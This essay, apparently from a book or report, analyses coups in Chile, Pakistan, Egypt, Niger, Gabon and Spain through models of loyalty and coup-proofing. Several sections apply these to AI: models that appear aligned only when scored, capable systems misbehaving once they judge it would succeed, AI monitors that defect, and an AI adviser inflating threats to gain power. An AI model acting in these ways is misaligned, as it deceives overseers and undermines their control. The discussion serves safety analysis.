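Pinochet himself gave the earliest date for his involvement in the coup. In a book published in 1979, he claimed that he had begun planning it in 1972, when he was chief of staff, under cover of updating the army's internal security plans. Timmermann treats this as propaganda by a ruler who was preparing a new constitution and wanted credit for the coup. Officers who had planned the coup said that Pinochet could never name anyone who had worked with him. One of them, General Nicanor Díaz Estrada, said Pinochet took no part until 9 September. Apart from the book, Timmermann found no evidence that Pinochet was working on a coup before the beginning of September.

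Téllez Lúgaro argues in *Ni tan pronto ni tan tarde* (2021) that this late date has become an official story, and that Pinochet had deceived Prats, Allende and some of the plotters. The evidence includes a coded note of 20 August in which Admiral Patricio Carvajal, who coordinated the plot, told another admiral that Pinochet was "totally" decided. A CIA review written within days of the coup said that the army and air force commanders approved the plan on 1 and 2 September and the group chose Pinochet as its head. An American embassy cable reported that Pinochet, Carvajal and the air force commander, Gustavo Leigh, met on 7 September and agreed to act on the 10th.

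The embassy cable is the best of this evidence because its writer could not have known how things would turn out. The CIA's informants described the coup's origins when its leader already ran the country, so they had reason to say he was involved early. We know of Carvajal's note from the memoirs of the admiral who received it.

In other records from the same days, Pinochet sounds less committed. On 8 September the CIA reported him as saying only that the army would not oppose the navy. Leigh told Díaz Estrada that day that the coup would take place on Monday if Pinochet accepted, but that he and the navy would act by Wednesday with or without Pinochet. American intelligence was inconsistent. According to a press report in the National Security Archive's collection, President Nixon's daily brief shortly before the coup said there was "no evidence of a tri-service coup plan".

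Pinochet probably moved towards the coup in stages. According to an account that Timmermann quotes, he told other generals on 27 August that intervention might become necessary. He had probably agreed to the coup by 7 September, and on the 9th he signed a note from the navy that set the date as the 11th. The two historians' dates are less than three weeks apart, but Allende appointed him between them. If Carvajal's note was accurate, Pinochet had already decided to overthrow Allende by the time he was appointed, but if he decided in September, he changed sides afterwards.

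On either account, other officers started the conspiracy without Pinochet, and he joined when it was likely to go ahead anyway. Plotters who met on 7 September had decided to find the army a new leader if he refused, so he might well have lost his command if he had stayed loyal. Letelier suggested to Prats at the time that Pinochet might be waiting to see which side had more generals, but did not persuade him.

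### Zia and Sisi

In Pakistan, Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto made Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq army chief in March 1976, passing over several more senior generals. Zia was deferential and had no political following. He had also presided over the court martial of officers accused of plotting against Bhutto, a sign of loyalty that is harder to fake than deference. A year later, the opposition accused Bhutto of rigging an election, and he used troops to control the protests. Zia overthrew him on 5 July 1977, promised elections within 90 days, and held power until his death in 1988. His government hanged Bhutto in 1979. Zia's loyalty may have been real when Bhutto promoted him, since the crisis that made Bhutto depend on the army came a year later.

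Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood, Egypt's first freely elected president, made Abdel Fattah el-Sisi defence minister and commander-in-chief in August 2012. Sisi had been head of military intelligence and was known for his piety, which led some observers to think he sympathised with the Brotherhood. His piety was some evidence of what he believed, but very little evidence of whom he would obey. After huge protests against Morsi began on 30 June 2013, Sisi publicly gave the politicians 48 hours to settle the crisis, a warning that Allende never got from Pinochet. He removed Morsi on 3 July and became president himself in 2014.

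These three cases were picked because they ended in coups, so they can't be used to estimate how often trusted commanders betray their leaders. But in all three, the commander turned against a leader whom mass unrest had already weakened.

### Why signs of loyalty lose their value

If a president promotes generals who seem loyal, ambitious generals will learn to seem loyal. Suppose that one general in five would join a coup that looked likely to succeed, and that the president looks for generals who denounce coups in front of their colleagues. The figures below are invented.

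| What generals know | Loyal generals who denounce coups | Disloyal generals who denounce coups | Chance that a denouncer is disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows that it matters | 60% | 15% | 6% |
| Some disloyal generals have noticed | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Nearly all of them have noticed | 60% | 90% | 27% |

In the first row, 48 of the 80 loyal generals denounce coups, but only 3 of the 20 disloyal ones do, so a president who chooses a denouncer has a 3 in 51 chance of choosing a disloyal general. In the second row, loyal and disloyal generals are equally likely to denounce coups, so he might as well choose at random. In the third, the generals are no less loyal, but the disloyal ones are more likely to denounce coups, so he would do better to choose someone who had kept quiet.

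A sign of loyalty stays more useful if a disloyal officer would have to risk or give up a lot to copy it. Prats risked his life on 29 June to stop a mutiny, and few plotters would do that. But Zia's part in punishing an earlier conspiracy shows that even these signs have limits. A president may learn from them that an officer is loyal now without learning what he will do in a crisis.

Deference is also easily mistaken for loyalty while an officer has a commander. A right-wing magazine quoted by Timmermann described Pinochet as having a loud voice with his subordinates and none with his superiors. Prats recommended Pinochet largely because of how he had behaved as a subordinate, but after the promotion Pinochet no longer had Prats above him.

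### Egorov and Sonin's viziers

A ruler who cannot trust signs of loyalty might choose someone who isn't clever enough to plot. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied this choice in "Dictators and Their Viziers" (a vizier is a ruler's chief minister). One of them wrote in a 2013 Moscow Times article, "Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent", that dictators generally prefer less competent but more loyal subordinates, because competent ones tend to recognise the leader's weaknesses and switch sides.

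In their model, the vizier can help an enemy overthrow the ruler, but he isn't sure whether the enemy is strong enough to win. A competent vizier is one who judges this well. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why that makes him dangerous. Suppose 30 of every 100 enemies are strong enough to win with the vizier's help. Keeping his post is worth 1 to him, a successful betrayal is worth 2, and a failed one is worth 0, so he will betray the ruler only if he thinks the enemy's chance of winning is above 50%.

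A vizier with no judgement gives every enemy a 30 per cent chance of being strong, so he always stays loyal. One with perfect judgement joins every strong enemy and no weak ones, so the ruler falls 30 times in 100. A vizier starts to act on his judgement once it is right more than 70 per cent of the time. At exactly 70 per cent, he correctly identifies 21 of the 30 strong enemies but also mistakes 21 of the 70 weak ones for strong. When he thinks an enemy is strong, he is therefore right only half the time, and betrayal is no better for him than keeping his job. All these viziers are equally selfish, and the one with no judgement is loyal only because he can't tell when betrayal would benefit him.

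The ruler can safely employ a more competent vizier if he pays more. If the post is worth 1.5, the vizier needs a 75 per cent chance of success before he will betray the ruler, so the ruler can trust anyone who is right no more than 87.5 per cent of the time. A vulnerable ruler has less choice. If 45 enemies in 100 are strong enough to win, then at the original pay he can trust only a vizier who is right no more than 55 per cent of the time. Egorov and Sonin add that promises of reward work only if the ruler can be trusted to keep them, and that the ruler must survive a betrayal to punish it.

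In this model the threat comes from an outside enemy, but Pinochet took power himself. A newer model by Scott Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, presented at the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026) session, lets the agent overthrow the ruler and take his place. Competent agents are more tempted to try, partly because they would be better at preventing later coups against themselves. Rulers choose moderately competent agents, though abler rulers are willing to employ abler ones. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* gives Stalin's deputy Molotov as an example of the middling agent. Kemal Atatürk was able enough to rely on the very capable İsmet İnönü. Idi Amin of Uganda had no regular deputy, which the model predicts for an incompetent ruler who fears losing a contest for power.

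Chile fits these models only loosely. Allende was an elected president, and Pinochet was next in seniority after Prats, so Allende may not have traded ability for loyalty. But many people thought Pinochet mediocre. A woman who later worked for his government told an interviewer that she had heard him described as good at carrying out orders, but never as a leader. This reputation did not protect Allende. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a dull deputy is safe for a ruler to appoint because he can't tell when the ruler is weak, but by September 1973 Allende's weakness was obvious. Pinochet also didn't need to devise a plot, because other officers brought him one.

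### The coup as a precedent for losing control of AI

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) matches each of six kinds of AI risk with a historical event. The Chilean coup represents sudden loss of control, in which an AI system rapidly becomes superintelligent and takes over. Chin notes that Allende could do little to stop the military from defecting, even though his coalition had won 44 per cent of the vote six months before the coup, up from 36 per cent in 1970. Chin thinks the coup illustrates how an established system can quickly lose control to a powerful entity with misaligned objectives, and how hard such a loss is to prevent or reverse. He grants that people carried out the whole coup, but thinks an AI system might one day organise something similar remotely. He adds that a takeover could be worse if the AI gained power quickly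 and with few warning signs.

The case supports part of this. The plotters coordinated in secret and took control within a day, and Chileans did not regain it for almost 17 years. But the armed forces gained no new abilities in September 1973, so the coup is a poor precedent for rapid growth in capability. It also required several services to cooperate, whereas Chin classifies sudden loss of control as the work of a single agent. There were also plenty of warning signs. Allende had seen a mutiny in June and expected another attempt, but he misjudged which side his army commander would take.

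Chin does not mention Pinochet's appointment, which seems to me the closer parallel with AI.

In training, developers reward a model for the good conduct they can see, much as Allende rewarded a general for sounding loyal. If a model whose goal is to help people and a model whose goal is a high score behave identically whenever someone is scoring them, developers will reward both equally.

Allende could only choose from the generals he had, whereas training changes the model itself and may produce the disposition developers want as well as the appearance of it. Training also applies far more pressure than a military career does. A general's superiors might judge his loyalty a few dozen times, but a model in training can go through millions of scored attempts, each of which adjusts it towards whatever earned the score.

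The first row of the table suggests keeping some tests of a model's behaviour out of training. Denouncing coups was informative while nobody knew that it mattered, and a test is likewise more informative if developers have never used it in training. But if they keep retraining a model until it passes the tests they kept back, those tests gradually become part of the training too.

Egorov and Sonin's model suggests a different problem, which better tests of present behaviour might not solve. Like their vizier, an AI system could become less safe without any change in its goals, by getting better at judging when misbehaviour would succeed.

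## Niger and Gabon, 2023: presidential guards that deposed their presidents

Pinochet could overthrow Allende because he commanded the army. Many presidents keep a guard outside the army's normal chain of command to protect them from their own soldiers. In 2023, two such guards deposed the presidents they protected. Niger's guard detained Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July, and Gabon's removed Ali Bongo Ondimba on 30 August.

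### Niger: the guard that had stopped a coup

General Abdourahamane Tchiani took command of Niger's presidential guard in 2011, under President Mahamadou Issoufou. Niger had had four coups since 1960, and in the 1999 coup the guard had shot the president dead. Issoufou still thought an elite guard would keep him safe. According to ADF's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023), he told Tchiani to make it a powerful force with sophisticated weapons. On 31 March 2021, two days before Bazoum was due to succeed Issoufou, a group of soldiers tried to seize power, and Tchiani's guard stopped them.

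Tchiani's men had put down a coup for Bazoum, which was better evidence of loyalty than Allende ever had from Pinochet. But they had also been protecting themselves, because the guard had done well under Issoufou and new military rulers might have disbanded it.

By 2023 Bazoum was threatening the guard's position. He had cut the guard from 2,000 men to about 700 and begun to examine its budget. That spring he replaced the armed forces' chief of staff, General Salifou Mody, and he later retired six other generals. Crisis Group's *The Attempted Coup in Niger* (2023) reports, citing sources close to the president, that his staff were also preparing a decree to remove Tchiani. Fear of dismissal seems to explain the coup better than Tchiani's stated reason, which was that the government was failing to provide security. Jihadist attacks had fallen significantly under Bazoum, and military leaders,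 including Mody, had credited him with this a few months before the coup. However, much of the evidence that Tchiani feared dismissal comes from Bazoum's side.

According to a Reuters reconstruction based on 15 interviews and published in VOA's *Analysts*, Tchiani sounded out a few commanders, then waited until large numbers of troops had left the capital, Niamey, for Independence Day celebrations a 20-hour drive away. Bazoum lived inside the guard's compound. On the morning of 26 July he saw that soldiers had surrounded his house and hurried to a safe room with secure communications. After several hours without rescue, he went back to his family.

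The presidency announced that the army and the National Guard, a separate force, were ready to attack the presidential guard, and National Guard troops took up positions around the compound. But the presidential guard was the best-equipped force in Niamey and was holding the president and his family. The service chiefs talked for hours and decided not to risk a battle. That evening ten officers from the main services, including the National Guard's second-in-command, announced on television that they had removed Bazoum. The army command backed them the next day, and the National Guard ended its siege. Tchiani did not appear on television until 28 July, after the other commanders had committed themselves.

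McCullough and Sandor (2024), in *Briefing*, say that 350 guards carried out the original blockade and that it looked like a mutiny. They doubt that patronage or coordination among officers can fully explain why the rest of the forces went along. The coup's leaders promised to correct the strategy against the insurgents and to expel French troops. McCullough and Sandor think these promises led soldiers to believe that everyone else would support the coup, so few resisted.

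Africa Confidential's *A coup foretold but not averted* (2023) reports that politicians and intelligence sources in Niamey had speculated for months about Bazoum's overthrow. Such rumours are of limited use in a country with Niger's history, because they don't show which general to watch. Bazoum seems to have identified the right general, but he was living in that general's compound while preparing to dismiss him.

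### Gabon: the father's man

Ali Bongo's family had ruled Gabon for 55 years. General Brice Oligui Nguema had been close to Ali's father, Omar, who was president until he died in 2009. Africanews' *Who is General Oligui Nguema, Gabon's new strongman* (2023) says that Oligui was posted to Morocco and Senegal after Ali took office, reportedly to keep him away from power. He later returned to run the secret service, and in 2019 became head of the Republican Guard, which protected the president.

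The guard's earlier record was mixed. In January 2019, while Bongo was abroad recovering from a stroke, one of its lieutenants led a few soldiers in seizing the state radio station. Loyal forces defeated them within hours, and the encyclopedia article *Gabonese Republican Guard* cites a report that the guard used armoured vehicles against them.

On 30 August 2023 the election commission declared that Bongo had won a third term. USIP's *What to Know About Gabon’s Coup* reports that guard officers arrested him within hours and named Oligui Nguema head of a transitional government. They annulled the election, which observers had criticised for irregularities, and accused Bongo of governing irresponsibly. Analysts quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Military soldiers oust unpopular president in oil-rich Gabon* thought the plotters had used public grievances as an excuse. Officers from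 the regular army appeared on television beside the guard, and no force fought for Bongo. Oligui Nguema won a presidential election in April 2025.

A threat of dismissal is less evident in Gabon than in Niger. The disputed election gave the guard a good opportunity, since few people were likely to defend a president who had just claimed an unpopular victory. Bangkok Post's *Gabon's army strongman, a 'Caesar' caring for his men* notes that Oligui Nguema had served Ali Bongo's father loyally before he turned on the son. Tchiani had also served his president's predecessor, for a decade, and both cases resemble that of al-Salih's mamluks, who killed their master's heir. But Ali Bongo had been in power for ten years when Oligui Nguema took over his guard, so he had not simply inherited his father's choice, as Turanshah had.

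Later coups fit the pattern only in part. In Madagascar in October 2025, an army unit rather than a guard took power after siding with protesters. In Niger in August 2026, the guard defended its ruler, Tchiani. Ehigiator (2026) reports in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* that the guard drove mutinous soldiers back from the palace and retook an air base with Russian help. An analyst interviewed in allAfrica's *Niger Coup Attempt* (2026) thought the episode had left Tchiani weaker and more dependent on Russia.

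### A model of the guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the *guardianship dilemma*. The usual view is that the dilemma gets worse as a state's enemies get stronger, because the ruler then needs a bigger army, which is better able to carry out a coup. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that this view overlooks the fact that a general who seizes power also takes over the ruler's enemies.

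In the model, a ruler chooses a general and decides how many soldiers and weapons to give him. The general's strength, S, is his competence multiplied by his resources. The ruler's security force has strength 1, and the outside threat, such as a foreign army or a rebellion, has strength T. The general then decides whether to attempt a coup, which succeeds with probability S/(S + 1). Afterward, whoever is in charge faces the outside threat, and a general who is still in place defeats it with probability S/(S + T).

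Ruling is worth 1 to the general, loyal service is worth b, and defeat is worth nothing. Attempting a coup costs him c, whether or not it works. He stays loyal if

b × S/(S + T) ≥ S/(S + 1) × S/(S + T) − c.

McMahon and Slantchev set b at 0.25 and c at 0.3 for their graphs, and compare a small threat of 1 with a large threat of 4. Against the small threat, a general with a strength of 4 has an 80 per cent chance of winning a coup and then an 80 per cent chance of surviving the enemy. A coup is therefore worth 0.64 minus its cost of 0.3, or 0.34, and loyalty is worth 0.20, so he rebels. Against the large threat, his chance of surviving the enemy falls to 50 per cent. A coup is then worth 0.10 and loyalty 0.125, so he stays loyal.

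A ruler who knows the size of the threat can keep the army weak enough to avoid a coup. At these values, the general will not attempt one if the army's strength is below about 2.2 when the threat is small, or about 4.5 when it is large. Allowing for the cost of an army, and with the general's competence set at 16 times her own, the ruler would ideally want strengths of 3 and 4. She can therefore have the army she wants against the large threat, but must keep it weaker than she would like against the small one. McMahon and Slantchev prove that no coup happens in the model's equilibrium when both sides know the size of the threat.

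The danger returns when only the general knows how large the threat is. This is a realistic assumption, since rulers employ soldiers partly to assess their enemies. The ruler must now choose one army for both possibilities, and these are her chances of staying in power:

| General's strength | If the threat is small | If the threat is large |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 69% (general loyal) | 35% (general loyal) |
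| 4 | 4% (general attempts a coup) | 50% (general loyal) |

The smaller army never rebels, but it will probably lose to a large threat. The larger army does better against a large threat, but if the threat is small, the general will use the army against the ruler. Given the larger army's extra cost, she should choose it only if she is about 96 per cent sure that the threat is large. Outside threats can therefore make an army more loyal, but a coup becomes possible again if the ruler is unsure how large the threat is.

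The model also implies that rulers should always hire the ablest general available and control him by limiting his resources, since an incompetent general would waste them. Egorov and Sonin's vizier model implies the opposite because it defines competence as skill at judging when to betray, rather than skill in fighting. McMahon and Slantchev traced Iraq's 27 most senior commanders at the end of the war with Iran in 1988 and found that Saddam Hussein kept at least 19 of them in their posts or promoted them. A ruler who feared able generals might have purged them after the war. McMahon and Slantchev acknowledge that this evidence is only suggestive, and they could not trace four of the men.

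### Where the model fits badly

McMahon and Slantchev cite other research that found fewer coups during wars and international crises, as their model predicts. They mention the Malian coup of March 2012 to show that a threat remains after the government it faced has fallen, since the new rulers still had to fight a Tuareg rebellion. But soldiers sometimes rebel because a war is going badly, and the same coup shows that a serious rebellion does not always keep an army loyal.

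The attempt against Tchiani is similar. Salah Ben Hammou, a scholar of coups, reports in The Conversation's *Niger’s failed coup is a warning to the Sahel’s military rulers* (2026) that civilian and military deaths approached 2,000 in 2025, and that the rebels included soldiers from the south-western front, where troops were short of supplies. A junior officer who expects to die at the front under the present leadership has much less to lose than the model's general, who expects a reasonable life if he stays loyal.

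The model also leaves out the risk of shrinking an existing guard. In it, the ruler sets the army's strength once, before the general decides what to do. Bazoum was reducing a guard that was already in place, and Tchiani could act before the cuts were finished. A ruler may therefore know how small a guard would be safe but have no safe way to reduce it to that size.

Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* adds that soldiers can betray a ruler without attempting a coup, by failing to defend him against a popular uprising or rebellion. Paine argues that this is the main reason dictators fear a competent army. Such an army often survives a change of regime, so it has little reason to fight for the old one. Only a radical movement that threatens everyone in the regime's elite gives a competent army a strong reason to stay loyal.

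This can reverse the effect of an outside threat. To illustrate in McMahon and Slantchev's terms, suppose the general with a strength of 4 faces the large threat and can stand aside. If he fights, he has a 50 per cent chance of keeping his present position and otherwise loses everything, so he does better to stand aside if the rebels would leave him more than half of what he has now. If the threat were three times as large, his chance of winning would fall to 25 per cent, and the rebels would only have to leave him more than a quarter.

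Niger's service chiefs did something similar in 2023, although they faced a mutinous guard rather than an uprising. Most of them may not have known about Tchiani's plan in advance. Bazoum lost power because they decided saving him was not worth fighting the guard.

### Coup-proofing and counterbalancing

*Coup-proofing* means the measures a ruler takes to make a coup less likely to happen or to succeed. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examines the measures taken in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. The rulers gave the most sensitive posts to relatives and members of their own ethnic or religious group. They built a second armed force alongside the army and set up several security agencies that watched the army and one another. They also encouraged professional skill in the regular army, and spent heavily on all these measures.

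A ruler can't fill a whole army with people he trusts if there are too few of them. Syria's Alawites, the religious community of the ruling Assad family, made up about 12 per cent of the population. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, there would have been about 14 for every 1,000 Syrians. Quinlivan compares this with slightly more than two police officers per 1,000 people in the United States and as many as 20 members of the security forces per 1,000 in a serious internal conflict. The Alawites could just about police the country, but they could not also supply a large army for foreign wars. The regime had to let other groups into the army and then find ways to protect itself from that army.

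Arab states had 55 coup attempts between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and about half succeeded. Attempts in Iraq and Syria later became much rarer. But Quinlivan chose three regimes that had survived, so his study cannot show how often the same methods fail. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that coup-proofing gives rulers more time, but that the general risk of a coup remains high even for those who last. An army organised to prevent coups also fights less well. The Assad regime fell in December 2024 to rebels, not to a coup, after much of its army stopped fighting.

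Rulers who use *counterbalancing* try to prevent coups by keeping separate armed forces that can resist one another. The political scientist Erica De Bruin has collected the most detailed evidence on whether this works. Her data, described in *6+1 Questions* (2021), cover security forces in 110 countries over fifty years and come from more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and news reports. Unlike many earlier studies, hers includes rulers who fell as well as rulers who survived.

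In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), De Bruin found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the army with separate armed forces. She also examined 16 attempts in detail, 12 of which failed. She found that separate forces helped mainly because some soldiers had a reason to resist, more than because plotters found it harder to coordinate. Members of a presidential guard or a militarised police force can expect new military rulers to demote or disband them.

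But counterbalancing did not reduce the number of attempts, and creating a new security force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. Regular soldiers may resent a new rival and act before it is ready. According to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's 2020 book, new militias and intelligence services raised the risk, while new presidential guards and militarised police forces had no statistically significant effect. De Bruin acknowledges that she cannot rule out another explanation, that rulers create new forces when they already expect a coup. She also found that armed counterweights make a coup attempt more likely to grow into a civil war. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but a coup attempt there in 1965 led to a civil war.

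Niger's National Guard served as a counterweight to the presidential guard, which was itself a counterweight to the regular military. The National Guard surrounded the presidential guard's compound, and by De Bruin's reasoning it should have resisted the coup if it expected to lose from it. However, its second-in-command joined the coup announcement that evening. The junta had a place for nearly every service, so probably none of them had much reason to fear demotion.

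### Using AI to guard against AI

Developers cannot review everything their AI systems do, so they use other AI systems as monitors. If a monitor is as capable as the systems it watches, and people see only what it reports, those people depend on it much as Bazoum depended on the soldiers around his house. A less capable monitor would be less dangerous but would also miss more. A record of reporting misconduct would not prove that a monitor is trustworthy. Tchiani's guard may have stopped a coup in 2021 to protect its own interests, and a misaligned monitor might likewise report other systems' misconduct because they were competing with it.

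Developers could also use several watchers. De Bruin's findings suggest this would help only if some of them resisted when another defected. Copies of one model may all fail in the same way, and even watchers of different kinds would need to be willing to resist. Human guards often resist because they expect to lose their posts. AI watchers may have no such motive, so developers might have to train them to resist and check whether the training worked.

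McMahon and Slantchev observe that governments accept the dangers of a powerful guardian more readily when they face more serious threats from elsewhere. A company or government that fears a competitor's AI could likewise give its own systems more power than it thinks safe. An outside enemy gives a government some protection against a coup, because a general who takes over must then fight that enemy. This deterrent might be weaker for an AI system, especially if its principal's rivals would be glad to use it themselves.

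A principal might also rely on the same system to estimate how dangerous its rivals are. The principal would then be like the ruler who doesn't know the size of the threat. In the example above, the ruler should hand over the larger army only if she is about 96 per cent sure that the threat is large, and an adviser who wanted the larger army would have a strong reason to tell her that it was.

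## Spain, 1981: a coup that failed in a night

On the evening of 23 February 1981, plotters took Spain's government and the lower house of parliament hostage and put tanks on the streets of Valencia. Spain's generals faced a choice similar to that of Niger's service chiefs in July 2023, who talked for hours and then decided not to fight for their president. Hardly any other Spanish commander joined the plotters, and the coup was over by noon on 24 February.

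### The night of 23 February

General Francisco Franco, who ruled Spain as a dictator until he died in 1975, had chosen Juan Carlos de Borbón to succeed him as head of state. The new king helped bring in democracy. Many officers resented this and blamed elected governments for high unemployment, concessions to the regions and killings by the Basque separatist group ETA. The prime minister, Adolfo Suárez, resigned in January 1981. On 23 February the deputies met to vote on his successor, so the plotters could capture nearly all of Spain's leading politicians in one room.

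Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero of the Civil Guard, a militarised police force, burst into the chamber at 6.23 pm with about 200 men, who fired into the air. One of his captains told the deputies to wait for "the competent military authority". In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch declared a state of emergency and sent out about 2,000 men and 50 tanks. He was one of the captains general who commanded Spain's military regions, and he hoped the others would follow him.

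The third leader, General Alfonso Armada, had been the king's tutor and then his aide, and had recently become deputy chief of the army staff. The plotters told other officers that the king supported them, and Armada's closeness to the king made this believable. General José Juste, whose armoured division near Madrid the plotters wanted to use, telephoned the palace to ask whether Armada was there. The king's secretary, Sabino Fernández Campo, told him that Armada was neither there nor expected. Most of the division stayed in barracks. Near Valencia, the colonel in charge of an air base threatened to send armed jets against the tanks sent to win his support.

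Shortly before midnight Armada went to parliament and proposed a coalition government led by himself. Tejero, who wanted military rule, replied that he hadn't stormed parliament for this. By then the king had been telephoning commanders for hours. At 1.14 am he appeared on Spanish television in the uniform of a captain general and said he had ordered the authorities to uphold the constitution. Milans del Bosch gave up at about 5 am and Tejero at midday. All three leaders received 30-year prison sentences.

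Tejero's disloyalty was already known. In 1978 he had planned to seize power while the king was abroad, but two officers who heard the plan informed their superiors. A court sentenced him to seven months in prison, and he remained in the Civil Guard. Armada's motives are less clear. His good standing with the king rested on decades of personal service, and he may have told himself that he was still serving the king.

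### What the files released in 2026 show

In February 2026, the Spanish government declassified 153 documents about the coup. The official announcement, La Moncloa's *The Government of Spain declassifies documentation on the attempted coup d'état* (2026), describes them as all the information found to date. However, *Spain releases secret 1981 coup documents after 45 years* (Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono, 2026) reports that the documents make up about a quarter of the material located so far, and that the full trial record is still secret.

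The files are mostly favourable to the king. According to Fernández Campo's notes, the king was listening to the vote on the radio when he heard the attack. *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup* (2026), an article in the Catalan newspaper Ara, describes an unsigned paper in which plotters listed their mistakes, the first of which was leaving the king free and treating him as a gentleman. Some of them had wanted to kill him if he refused to join. But in another file, from almost a year after the coup, Spain's intelligence service, CESID, reported suspicions that he had met secretly with some of the main plotters to protect the crown's reputation at their trial.

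The files also show that at least six CESID officers knew of the coup beforehand or planned to support it. Courts convicted only one of them. The service had warnings. Ara's *A group of coup plotters with links to Tejero planned to kill* describes an unsigned document from November 1980 about plans circulating in the Civil Guard. But a warning is less useful when some of the people who should act on it support the plotters.

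The main dispute is whether the king had encouraged Armada, as Tejero and others later claimed. Sceptics point out that he took almost seven hours to appear on television. Soldiers held the state broadcaster's headquarters for part of that time, and its director could not send camera crews to the palace until they left. Ara's *What do the 23-F papers leave unresolved?* (2026) cites an hour-by-hour account, also unsigned, in which the king sent a written order to all the captains general at 10.35 pm. That makes it unlikely that he was still undecided at one in the morning, but it reveals little about what he had told Armada in the months before. The files contain no record of his earlier calls to the commanders or of the plotters' calls from parliament, and they don't show how many of Armada's proposed ministers knew about his plan.

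### Joining the side that looks like winning

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in his book *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup is a *coordination game*, in which each person wants to do what the others do and so has to guess what that will be. He based this on coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000 and on hundreds of hours of interviews about attempts in Ghana. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* contrasts his view with the views that coups are like battles, which the side with more firepower wins, or like elections, which the more popular side wins.

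Most officers don't want to end up on the losing side or fire on fellow soldiers. Plotters therefore try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded, which Singh calls "making a fact". This would explain why plotters so often seize radio and television stations, and why few coups involve much bloodshed.

Spain's plotters did a poor job of convincing people that the coup was succeeding. They held the state broadcaster for more than an hour without announcing a victory, while a private radio station kept transmitting from inside parliament. They had promised that a military authority would soon arrive, which became less believable as the hours passed and nobody came. Their best argument was that the king was on their side, but they had left his telephone working, so he could deny it.

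Controlling the news is not always enough for a coup to succeed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that Turkish plotters took over two television channels and a newspaper in 2016 and still failed. Singh argues that the message must also be convincing. According to the review, this explanation is less persuasive for a 1967 attempt in Ghana, which collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters. The officers' loyalty seems to have mattered more than anything the plotters announced.

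### A game for two commanders

Singh uses a standard game in which two players want to act together but disagree about what to do. In the version below, which has invented payoffs, one commander sympathises with the coup and the other prefers the elected government. Each can join the coup or refuse. The first number in each cell is the sympathiser's payoff and the second is the loyal commander's.

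| | Loyal commander joins | Loyal commander refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Sympathiser joins** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Sympathiser refuses** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If the two commanders choose differently, their troops fight and both get nothing. Suppose the sympathiser thinks the loyal commander will join with probability q. Joining is worth 3q to the sympathiser and refusing is worth 1 − q, so he joins if q is above 25 per cent. By the same reasoning, the loyal commander joins a coup he dislikes if he is more than 75 per cent sure that the sympathiser will.

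Suppose a coup sympathiser and a loyal commander each think the other is equally likely to join or refuse. The sympathiser joins, the commander refuses, and they fight. A believable announcement could change what they do without changing their political opinions. If it says the coup has won, each might raise their estimate of the chance that the other will join to 80 per cent, and then both join. If it says the coup has failed, each might lower that estimate to 20 per cent, and then both refuse.

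The game also shows why a broadcast can do more than private calls. A general who took a call from the king learned what the king wanted but not what the other generals would do. After the broadcast, every commander knew that the king opposed the coup and that all the others knew it too. Still, no other captain general had brought out his troops by the time of the broadcast at 1.14 am, so the calls and the written order had probably done the most to stop the coup from spreading.

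In *Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book, Sutton (2016) objects that the theory assumes both sides care more about avoiding bloodshed than about their own beliefs. The game can allow for a loyal commander who would rather fight a coup than join it, by making refusal worth 2 to him instead of 0 when the sympathiser joins. He then does better by refusing, whether the sympathiser joins or refuses. A sympathiser who is more than 75 per cent sure that he faces such a commander will also refuse.

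### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count a coup attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts in that period, of which 227 succeeded. By October 2024 their list had grown to 491 attempts and 245 successes, still about half. In August 2026 they added the latest attempt in Niger and announced that substantial revisions would follow.

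The success rate depends partly on what researchers count. Singh's list has 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded, or 51 per cent, which is close to Powell and Thyne's rate. But a list from the Center for Systemic Peace has 530 attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 210 succeeded, or 40 per cent.

Singh found that coups led from the top of the army succeed more often than those led from the middle or the bottom. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) has the best recent figures, based on 477 attempts sorted by whether the leader belonged to the political elite. Officers in that elite, such as service chiefs and members of ruling juntas, succeeded 76.4 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for other officers, mostly of low or middle rank.

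According to War on the Rocks, Singh attributes senior generals' higher success rate in coups to soft power, since they have the connections to make a coup look already settled. Sutton thinks they may simply command more force. Colonels and majors, who succeed less often, are often the ones who directly command fighting units, which supports Singh's explanation, though a general can usually give them orders. Armada and Milans del Bosch failed despite their high rank, as did the leaders of the 1991 Soviet coup attempt, which had the support of the top commanders.

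A success rate near one half does not mean that a typical government would have an even chance of surviving a coup. Powell and Thyne leave out plots that never became open attempts, such as Tejero's in 1978. In *When Coups Win*, Capozza (2026) argues that plotters move as soon as their chances justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate measures how much risk they will accept, and we can learn little from it about the governments they attack. As in the timing model for Garbo, plotters who face a harder target may wait longer or give up, and those who still try may succeed as often as before.

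### Why some armies hardly ever try

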